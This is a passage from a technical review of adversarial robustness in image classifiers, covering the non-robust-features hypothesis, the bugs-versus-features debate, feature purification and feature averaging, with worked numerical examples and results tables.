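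Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets of images that they classified with at least 90% confidence, but even the most robust confidently accepted an enormous range of images that no person would. Samples from these sets began to look like the object only in the few classes with the lowest dimensions. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so samples that reach 90% lie well outside the networks' usual operation. Even so, a recognisable gradient at a photograph of a cat reveals very little about which other inputs the network would call a cat.

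A gradient or visualisation of a network's score reveals little about how the network computes it. Suppose one network computes its cat score with a single unit, as w·x, and another adds up ten redundant units that each contribute a tenth of w·x. Both scores have the gradient w, and the same picture maximises both, so gradients and visualisations of the score can't distinguish the two networks. Methods that break down the activations or trace the connections between units can.

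## Does robustness come from dropping fragile features?

Robust networks use fine detail less than standard networks do, and retraining their last layer on clean images can remove much of their robustness. Both findings fit an explanation that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that ordinary photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label, but that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Networks learn to use them in standard training because they improve accuracy, so an attacker can fool the network by reversing them. In adversarial training, the perturbed images make these patterns misleading, so the network stops relying on them.

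### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than researchers who model it as a direction in a layer's activations. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

- f is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0.
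- f is γ-robustly useful if the average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] is at least γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful, non-robust feature points to the correct class on average, but not under attack. Suppose the attacker can shift the value of any feature by 0.2. A feature with a usefulness of 0.5 drops to 0.3 under attack. One with a usefulness of 0.1 drops to −0.1, so on average it points to the wrong class.

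The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum. In the simplest version of the standard loss, only a feature's usefulness matters, so a fragile feature counts as much as a robust one that predicts the label equally well. The adversarial loss depends on how useful a feature remains after the attack. Putting weight on the second feature above would raise this loss, so training removes that weight.

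This is slightly too simple when there are many features, because the attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image. If the perturbation that reverses one feature leaves another intact, the two together may be robust even if neither is robust alone. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as preventing the network from learning a useful but non-robust combination of features.

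### One strong input and 10,000 weak ones

The same group had already constructed a problem in which standard and adversarial training produce classifiers that rely on different features (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*). The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak inputs, say 10,000, is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

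The sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An ideal classifier would hardly need the strong input, which contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to the log-odds, while the weak inputs together contribute 18 on average.

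An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak input by 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls to about 0.1%. The same shift moves the strong input only from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong input is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

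Adversarial training finds the second classifier because putting weight on a weak input does more harm than good under attack. A weight of w adds 0.03w on average, but the attacker takes away 0.06w. If the attacker's budget were 0.02, each weak input would still add 0.01w after the attack, so the budget determines which features count as fragile. Tsipras and colleagues proved the contrast between the two kinds of training for a standard type of linear classifier. Their proof requires the weak inputs to have a mean of at least 4/√d, where d is the number of weak inputs. For 10,000 weak inputs, the minimum is 0.04, slightly above the mean of 0.03 in this example.

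They also proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in this problem, however much training data it has. After the attack, the weak inputs look exactly like those of the other class. Suppose the true label is +1, the strong input is +1, and the weak inputs now point to −1. On unaltered data this combination almost always comes from class −1, with a strong input that happens to be wrong, so an accurate classifier has to predict −1. A classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. If it gets 99% of clean inputs right, it gets at most 19% of attacked ones right.

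The proof has the same weakness as the striped example in the TRADES paper, because the attack moves inputs to places where the other label is more likely to be correct. This may not happen with real data. Ilyas and colleagues illustrated a case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an accurate, fragile one. Still, Tsipras and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the proof's in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to input features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored all features below some level of correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier.

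Adversarial training can reduce a fragile feature's weight without removing the feature. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normal distributions, opposite means and the same variances. The best linear classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so a faint signal with very little noise gets a large weight. Under an ℓ2 attacker, the robust learner keeps the true means but overestimates the variances, which matters most where the variance is small. For example, if one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, standard training gives the second ten times the weight of the first. If the attacker's budget is large enough to raise the learner's estimate of the smaller variance from 0.01 to 0.137, their formula raises the estimate of the larger one from 1 to 1.19, and the second direction gets slightly less weight than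 the first. The classifier still uses the second direction, but the attacker gains much less by changing it.

### Datasets that contain only some of the features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features by altering the training data instead of the training method. They first trained a robust network on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and used it to build a "robust dataset". For each training image, they chose a second image at random and used image inversion to alter it so that its activations just before the last layer matched those of the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label. The features that the robust network uses should then predict the label, and any others should not, because they come from the randomly chosen image. As a control, they made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way with a standard network.

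They then trained new networks on these datasets without any attacks, and tested them on the original test images.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
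| Non-robust dataset, standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore gave a network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training gives.

In their other experiment, they took each training image, chose a wrong class, and used PGD to alter the image until a standard network put it in that class, which then became its label. To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. One version of the dataset used a random wrong class for each image, and the other used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". New networks trained on these images were tested on unaltered images with the correct labels. They scored 63.3% for the random version and 43.7% for the next-class version, where guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

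The next-class version is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and score close to zero. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset the same way but with a robust network. The network trained on it gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next label in the list for 65.5%. With the standard network's perturbations, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%, so those perturbations must have contained something that helps to recognise real deer.

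In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured a flaw in the random version. Visible features start out unrelated to a random label, so even a slight push towards the target class makes them weakly predictive. A linear classifier using only ten provably robust features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random version. It scored 6.8%, below chance, after training on the next-class version, so leakage can't explain the next-class result.

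On this account, an attack computed on one network often works on another because both have learned the same fragile features from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

### How useful are the fragile features?

The relabelling experiment has since worked on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on five datasets of small scans and tissue pictures. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on a tissue dataset where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays where guessing gives 50%. The experiment used only random target classes, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

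Their adversarially trained networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate on clean images than networks with standard training, but did better on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images in four of the five datasets. On the tissue images, standard training gave 88.6% accuracy on clean images and 24.9% on damaged ones, while adversarial training gave 76.1% and 45.8%. If fragile features cause this difference, they are useful mainly on data very similar to the training set.

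Even on unaltered images, a useful feature points to the correct class only on average. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that a standard network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. These made up about 4% to 5% of the validation set, depending on the architecture and budget. A standard ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of such photographs correctly once their high frequencies were removed, and the researchers conclude that fine detail had misled it. Some of this recovery would occur anyway, because the network started at 0% on these photographs and its accuracy could not fall. The robust ResNet-50 was still less accurate overall, at 70.4% compared with 76.15% for the standard one.

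In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a pattern should count as a feature if it helps with only one kind of training. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained networks on each, using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels, which learn by comparing altered copies of each image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

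They had extracted the fragile patterns from a network trained with labels, which might have favoured supervised learning. But patterns extracted from the other kinds of network were just as specialised. Those from the network that compares copies gave 60.0% accuracy with that network's own training method and 18.7% with supervised learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This weakens the idea that the data alone determines which fragile features exist. It affects the explanation of adversarial training less, because that explanation only requires that a classifier trained with labels uses such features and that an attacker can reverse them.

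### Attacks that are "just bugs"

Another objection is that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while trying to keep ten others correct. Each step of the attack lowered the first network's loss for the wrong class and the other ten's average loss for the right class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

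He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for only 2.5% of unaltered test images and the next label in the list for 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. With ordinary PGD, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. This confirms that PGD perturbations carry useful patterns, but the network still relied more on the visible features. In Ilyas and colleagues' original experiment, which used a small ℓ2 budget, the network relied more on the fragile features. The preference for fragile features therefore seems to depend on the method used to make the perturbations.

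Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile pattern to learn. Each of his images was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were flipped. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had memorised nearly all of them, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had presumably bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled images.

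He also called Ilyas and colleagues' definition "vacuous". For any robust feature, one can define a second function that gives the same value on every image the dataset could contain, but the opposite value on slightly perturbed images. This second function is equally useful and completely fragile, so by the definition every dataset has non-robust features, whether or not any network would learn them. The experiments are less vulnerable to this objection than the definition, because if the original network had used such a function, the next network would have learned nothing about real images from its perturbations.

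In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that bugs exist and denied having claimed otherwise. They later added a footnote to their paper to make this explicit. They argued that repairing bugs would not be enough, because standard training would still pick up useful features that an attacker can reverse. They also noted that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones from which nothing could be learned, as their account predicts.

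### Separating bugs from features

Neither side had measured how many ordinary attacks are of each kind. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with a score based on transfer. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture and method but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They measured how far the attack moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions, and divided this distance by the typical distance between clean images of the original and target classes.

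Suppose the average output for a clean cat image typically differs by 0.8 from that for a clean deer image. If attacking a cat image moves the average output by 0.76, the score is 0.95, and the other networks also respond almost as they would to a deer. If the output moves by only 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the attack has exploited a peculiarity of one network. Crawford and colleagues call attacks with scores near zero adversarial bugs and treat the rest as attacks on features of the data.

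To check the score, they made non-transferring attacks with Nakkiran's method, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the attacked images. The network then gave the correct label in about 86% of cases. After ordinary PGD attacks, it still gave the attacker's label 95% of the time under the same changes. A feature that the network has learned should survive changes it was trained to ignore, so this difference supports the distinction between attacks that use learned features and attacks that don't.

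The table shows the results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| Training | Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks that look like bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
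| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

These attacks had to make the network predict a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the robust accuracies are higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

Most successful attacks exploit bugs when the budget is very small, but more of them change features as it grows. Adversarial training protects against both. At a budget of 3/255, the standard network failed almost completely, and about 40% of the successful attacks were bugs. The adversarially trained network still classified 83.2% of images correctly at that budget, compared with 87.8% of clean ones, so few attacks of either kind can have worked. Its features were also harder to change. Crawford and colleagues used the four other networks to find the smallest perturbation that altered features enough to fool the network under test. It averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) for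 standard networks and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarially trained ones.

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts the greater resistance of the features but not the protection against bugs, because a network could drop every fragile feature and still have bugs.

The two kinds of protection can also occur separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, SAM raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the smallest perturbation needed to change the features stayed at 0.013. SAM had apparently removed bugs without making the features less fragile, although others had suggested that it makes networks somewhat robust by teaching them more robust features. At 8/255, robust accuracy with SAM was 0.6%, so removing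 bugs achieves very little at the budget that most researchers use.

The score depends on networks with different starting weights learning the same features. If only one network learned a useful pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. An attack on a flaw that all five networks shared because of their architecture would count as an attack on features. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds of attack as ends of a continuous range, so the percentages depend on the chosen cutoff.

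### Why the robust dataset falls short

Ilyas and colleagues' new network, trained on the robust dataset, had only part of the original network's robustness. They attributed this to imperfect generalisation and to differences between the altered images and real ones. The gap widens under stronger attacks. Li and colleagues measured 18.9% robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 8.2% in a comparison without data augmentation. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on a robust dataset had 42.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. At 8/255 it had 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

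Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that robust features are not sufficient and that some of the weakness lies in the model. When Crawford and colleagues scored the successful attacks at 8/255, only 9.6% looked like bugs, an obvious candidate for the source of that weakness. The rest changed features that the other networks trained on the robust dataset also used.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new networks had again learned fragile features, even though the data was meant to exclude them. As a test, they used one of these networks to build a second robust dataset. Its images mostly looked like the unrelated pictures used as starting points, as images made by inverting standard networks do.

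A robust feature can be made of many fragile ones. The outline of a wing, for example, consists of thousands of small differences between neighbouring pixels. An adversarially trained network has to combine these differences in a way that survives an attack, but a network trained normally on pictures of that outline may rely on a few of them. If Crawford and colleagues are right, training on a particular dataset can't ensure that a network uses robust features, because the same images allow both computations. The low robust accuracy would then be evidence against the idea that filtering the data is enough to produce robustness, but not against the importance of features.

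### Dropped from use, or dropped from the network?

Ilyas and colleagues' account explains why PGD perturbations can teach a network about real images, why attacks transfer, and why robust networks usually lose clean accuracy. It is much less specific about what happens inside the network. In their framework, the features already exist and the classifier only chooses a weight for each, but a deep network also has to compute its features and store them in layers of limited size.

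A network can therefore ignore a feature without losing it. This apparently happened in the robust networks whose last layers Carletti and colleagues retrained, at least at large budgets. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also criticizes the account for leaving out how a network represents its features. In that paper's very small models, however, the robust networks represent fewer features and lose the fragile ones.

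The broad definition of a feature also makes it hard to distinguish dropping a feature from cleaning one up. Suppose adversarial training takes a fragile detector of wings and removes the small, noisy components of its weights, so that it still responds to wings but an attacker can no longer switch it off. Advocates of a rival theory, feature purification, would say that training has cleaned up an existing feature. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the old and new detectors are different functions, so the network has dropped a non-robust feature and gained a robust one. Both descriptions predict the same accuracies, so choosing between them requires comparing the detector's weights before and after adversarial training.

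## Does adversarial training learn new features or clean up old ones?

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) compared neurons' weights before and after adversarial training and found that most had barely changed direction. They concluded that standard training already finds most of what a robust network needs. In their account, each neuron learns a useful pattern plus a faint trace of every other pattern, and adversarial training removes the traces. They proved this for a two-layer network on artificial data. A later proof shows that, for a different kind of artificial data, adversarial training instead makes the network rely on different features.

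### Inputs made of a few patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li used sparse coding, a common model of images, sound and text. It starts from a dictionary of d patterns, M₁ to M_d, which all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each input is a weighted sum of these patterns plus noise:

x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise

Only about k of the coefficients z are non-zero, where k is less than √d. Most of these have a size of about 1/√k, so the whole signal has a length of about 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, w*·z, where all the weights are of similar size.

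For example, suppose there are 10,000 patterns, 25 of them are active in each input, every active coefficient is 0.2 or −0.2, and every label weight is 1. The 25 active coefficients typically add up to about 1 or −1. Without noise, a linear classifier that adds up all 10,000 coefficients is always right. But an attacker can move the sum by 1 by changing each coefficient by 0.0001, a perturbation of length only 0.01.

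A ReLU network can avoid this problem if each neuron detects one pattern and outputs zero until that pattern's coefficient exceeds a threshold. Tiny changes to the 9,975 inactive patterns then have no effect. The attacker has to change the 25 active ones instead, and needs a perturbation of length about 0.2 to move the sum of their coefficients by 1. A perturbation much larger than that changes the correct label, so no classifier can withstand it. A robust network therefore exists for this data, but standard training doesn't find it.

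### How the mixtures form

The network in the proof has one layer of trained neurons and adds up their outputs with fixed weights. At random initialization, some neurons point slightly more towards one pattern than towards the others. Gradient descent increases this difference until each of these neurons responds mainly to its pattern.

Each update also adds a little of all the other patterns. Let D be the label direction, w*₁M₁ + … + w*_dM_d. For one neuron, the part of the update that lies along D is approximately the average over the training inputs of

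(size of the error) × (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0) × y(w*·z)

The label y is the sign of w*·z, so the last factor is never negative, and neither are the other two. Standard training therefore keeps pushing the neuron towards D. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that many neurons end up close to a multiple of

M_j + c · (the sum of w*_i M_i over all the other patterns)

where c is roughly k/d. They call the second part a dense mixture. With enough noise in the data, no classifier could rely on D alone, but gradient descent only checks whether a small step reduces the loss at that moment. Even a network that starts with pure patterns picks up mixtures if standard training continues.

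In the example with 10,000 patterns, suppose each neuron holds its own pattern plus 0.005 of each of the others. The table compares such a neuron with a purified one that holds only its own pattern.

| Contribution to the neuron's weighted sum | With mixture | Purified |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pattern, when active | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The other active patterns in a clean input, typically | 0.005 | 0 |
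| A perturbation of length 0.5 along the shared mixture | about 0.25 | 0.005 |

The clean input barely activates the mixture because only 25 of the mixture's 10,000 components are active, and their contributions partly cancel because their signs differ. The perturbation changes each coefficient by only 0.005, but the effects of these changes all have the same sign, so they add up.

Suppose a neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is between −0.1 and 0.1, and otherwise outputs the amount by which the sum falls outside that range. On a clean input, only about 25 neurons respond, and their outputs add up to at most about 2.5. An adversarial perturbation pushes thousands of neurons that normally output zero past the threshold together. Each contributes about 0.15 to the wrong answer, for a total of roughly 1,500. In the purified network, the same perturbation leaves all of these neurons at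 zero.

Purification hardly changes the weights. The mixture it removes has 9,999 components of 0.005 each, so its squared length is about 0.25, compared with 1 for the neuron's own pattern. The cosine similarity between the old and new weight vectors is therefore 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. A researcher who looked only at this similarity might conclude that adversarial training had done very little.

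### What the theorems establish

For this data, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but close to zero robust accuracy against perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√k. Neither unlimited training data nor weight decay (a penalty on large weights) helps, so the fragility can't come from overfitting a small dataset. The perturbation that fools the network depends only on the data and the label, not on the random starting weights, so it also fools other networks trained independently. This is another explanation for why attacks transfer.

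Continuing from the standard network, adversarial training gives nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation within the budget. The squared change in the weights, summed over all neurons, is a vanishing fraction of the total squared weight. In the proof, training on a one-step attack is enough, but on CIFAR-10 one-step training can collapse completely, so this part of the theory doesn't carry over to real networks in general.

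They also proved a lower bound on the error of some models under attack, regardless of how the models are trained. Linear classifiers, polynomials of any fixed degree and the network's neural tangent kernel misclassify about half of all inputs or more, even when the data has no noise. The neural tangent kernel is a simplified version of the network in which the random starting weights determine when each neuron is active, and training only chooses how to combine the results. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/k¹⁰⁰ is enough to cause these errors, while the adversarially trained ReLU network withstands about 1/k^1.76. The simpler models fail because they can't ignore small coefficients while responding to large ones.

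Allen-Zhu and Li think this supports the observation, by Mądry and colleagues among others, that robustness requires a more complex model. But the theorem is about the kind of function a model can compute, and the neural tangent kernel fails even with very many neurons.

### Weights before and after, in deep networks

To test for purification, Allen-Zhu and Li trained CIFAR-10 networks normally, continued with adversarial training, and compared neurons' weights by cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. If purification occurs, the similarity between a neuron's standard and robust weights should be high for most neurons (say, 0.8 or more), but low between trained and random starting weights and between different neurons (say, 0.2 or less). They reported this pattern in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in ResNet-34. ResNet-34's clean accuracy was over 80% after standard training and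 over 65% after adversarial training, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%.

For ResNet-34, they examined one layer at a time. They froze the layers below it at adversarially trained weights, reset the others, and trained the reset layers first on clean images and then on attacked ones. After the clean stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the lower layers came from a robust network. Carletti and colleagues also found in their last-layer experiments that robust early layers were not enough to make a network robust.

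Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial stage once the network matched the accuracy of the original robust network, because neurons can drift or even swap places if training continues. Stopping then favours small changes, and any short period of further training tends to leave weights near where they started. The measurements show that a small change can be enough to make a standard network robust, but not that adversarial training from random weights gives nearly the same neurons as standard training. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the mixtures from the beginning, but matching the neurons of two separately trained networks is difficult.

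The theory also predicts that perturbations against a standard network should combine many patterns, while those against a robust network should combine few. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li used a robust network's features as a dictionary and reconstructed perturbations with as few entries as possible. Perturbations against standard networks did need more entries, and those against robust networks looked more like real images. These results fit purification, but they would also fit Srinivas and colleagues' explanation for recognisable gradients, which doesn't involve mixtures in the weights.

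### When the faint signal is in the data

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, built the distinction between robust and non-robust features into their data. Each input is made of patches, and each class has a robust pattern u and a non-robust pattern v. A few patches contain a strong u, as a few parts of a photograph might show a cat's ears. Many more contain a faint v, like a texture blended into the background. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is large enough to erase v and insert another class's v, but too small to erase u.

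A network can classify clean inputs almost perfectly with either pattern alone, so the outcome depends on which one it learns faster. In the simulation, one patch contained u at strength 2 and 15 patches contained v at strength 1. The activation function is cubic for small inputs, so the weight on a pattern initially grows in proportion to the sum of the pattern's cubed strengths across patches. That sum is 2³ = 8 for u and 15 × 1³ = 15 for v. Growth is also proportional to the square of the current weight, so an early lead widens. Once the weight on v is large enough to classify the training data, the loss is nearly zero and the weight on u stops growing while it is still small.

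With an attack budget of 1.2, the attacker can reduce u from 2 to 0.8 and can erase v. Growth on u then slows to 0.8³, or about 0.5, and growth on v stops. At first, however, the attack does little damage, because it follows the network's gradient, which is still small. Adversarial training therefore begins by learning v, as standard training does. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the weight on v stalled and the weight on u began to grow.

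Li and Li proved that standard training in this setting gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives nearly perfect robust accuracy. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, they started adversarial training from random weights.

They then tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Using Ilyas and colleagues' inversion method, they built robust and non-robust versions of each dataset and measured networks' accuracy on both during training. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust versions, while adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on the robust ones. But a network that had only cleaned up its old features might also do better on the robust versions, so this experiment can't show whether the features were replaced or cleaned up. The robust datasets are also imperfect.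 Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images still learned fragile features.

### Why the two proofs disagree

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|
| What an input contains | A few patterns from a large dictionary, all relevant to the label | A strong, rare signal and a faint, common one, either sufficient for the label |
| Source of the fragility | Mixtures that training adds to the weights | The faint signal, which the attacker can reverse |
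| Start of adversarial training | A standard network | Random weights |
| Effect of adversarial training | Removes a small part of each neuron | Holds back the faint signal and strengthens the strong one |

Each result follows closely from its assumptions about the data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, dropping a dictionary pattern would only lose information about the label, so the network has to keep the patterns and remove the mixtures. In Li and Li's model, cleaning up a neuron that detects v would not help, because v itself is fragile.

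Which pattern standard training favours also depends on the activation function. With a fourth power instead of a cube, the growth rates in the simulation would start from 2⁴ = 16 for u and 15 for v, so standard training should favour u, the robust pattern. Li and Li exclude such cases by assuming that v has the larger sum for whichever power the network uses.

The two theories imply different changes in the weights when adversarial training starts from a standard network. Suppose a neuron detects only v after standard training, and adversarial training then adds a weight on u that is three times as large. The cosine similarity between its old and new weights would be 1/√10, or 0.32. The high similarities in AlexNet and ResNet-34 therefore support purification in networks that start from standard training, but this evidence is limited because the adversarial stage was short.

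Photographs may well contain both kinds of fragility. The relabelling experiments found that PGD perturbations carry useful information, which seems to support the view that the data contain fragile signals. However, a dense mixture points along the label direction, so a new network might also learn something useful from it. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that Ilyas and colleagues' method is similar to adding dense mixtures to the training data. But the very small networks in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* dropped fragile features entirely, contrary to the claim that adversarial training removes none.

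### Neurons that average several features

Standard training can also produce fragile neurons by merging features. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data made of well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. They proved that gradient descent with extremely small steps leads a two-layer ReLU network to an accurate but fragile solution, even though a much more robust network of the same type exists. Implicit bias is this tendency of a training algorithm to choose one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well.

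*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectured that each neuron ends up pointing towards the average of all the cluster centres in a class. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved this for cluster centres at right angles to each other.

For example, suppose each class has 50 clusters, and all 100 centres have length one and are at right angles to each other. The averaging network in effect adds up how far an input lies along each positive centre and subtracts the same sum for the negative centres. An input at a positive centre scores 1. An attacker can move it by 0.01 away from each positive centre and by 0.01 towards each negative one. This perturbation has a length of only 0.1, but it lowers the positive sum by 0.5 and raises the negative sum by 0.5, so the score falls to zero. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can withstand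 perturbations of nearly 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

No single pattern dominates these neurons, unlike the neurons with dense mixtures. The cosine similarity between the average of 50 centres and any one centre is 0.14. To turn the averaging network into one with a neuron for each cluster, adversarial training would have to change the direction of the weights almost completely. But the three papers analyse standard training, so they don't establish that adversarial training does this.

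Min and Vidal show that a network can avoid averaging clusters without adversarial training. They changed the activation function so that a neuron responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. This favours neurons that point at individual clusters, and in their experiments it made shallow networks more robust on real data.

Li, Pan and colleagues changed the labels instead. They proved that standard training separates the features if the labels identify the cluster and not just the class. To test this, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes, with its outputs then combined into the two groups, was more robust on the two-group task than one trained only on the two groups. But standard training on all ten classes still gives almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget, so either averaging also happens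 within each class or most of the fragility has other causes.

### Starting from a standard network

If standard training finds most of the useful features, a network trained that way should be a good starting point for adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li compared adversarial training from standard-trained weights and from random weights, using ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, starting from standard-trained weights gave 46.0% robust and 73.7% clean accuracy, compared with 45.7% and 71.6% from random weights. The results for three other attack settings were similar.

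In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that keeps the total number of epochs fixed. They used standard training for the first 20 of 100 epochs and PGD training for the rest. Compared with adversarial training alone, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.63% to 71.33%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 36.25% to 36.70%. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly. The clearest benefit was that training took about 17% less time, because standard epochs don't need attacks. Results were best when standard training made up 10% to 30% of the epochs. At 50%, both clean and robust accuracy were more than three points lower than with adversarial training alone.

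Most of the robustness appeared within a few epochs of the switch. Purification would explain this, since removing mixtures should be quicker than learning features from scratch. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare neurons' weights, and a network with good early features might also learn new ones quickly. Some of their baselines were also weak. Their TRADES network had 23.65% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, less than half the figure in the original paper, so small differences in their results are weak evidence about well-tuned training.

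Adversarial training that starts from a standard network can also fail badly when the task changes. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks with standard training on large datasets and trained them adversarially on smaller, more specialised datasets. They either kept the perturbation budget fixed or started with standard training and gradually raised the budget. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for a Swin transformer with a final budget of 4/255.

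| Dataset | Fixed budget: clean / robust | Rising budget: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech (varied objects) | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% |
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |

With the fixed budget, the networks started learning the new task late. In runs at 4/255, accuracy on held-out images took about 10 epochs to pass 5% on Caltech, about 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the attacks distort the features the network needs for the new task. The delay is consistent with purification, which assumes that standard training has already found the relevant features. A network pretrained on general photographs may have few features that distinguish one aircraft model from another, and adversarial training from the first epoch seems to be a poor way to learn them.

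### From two layers to many

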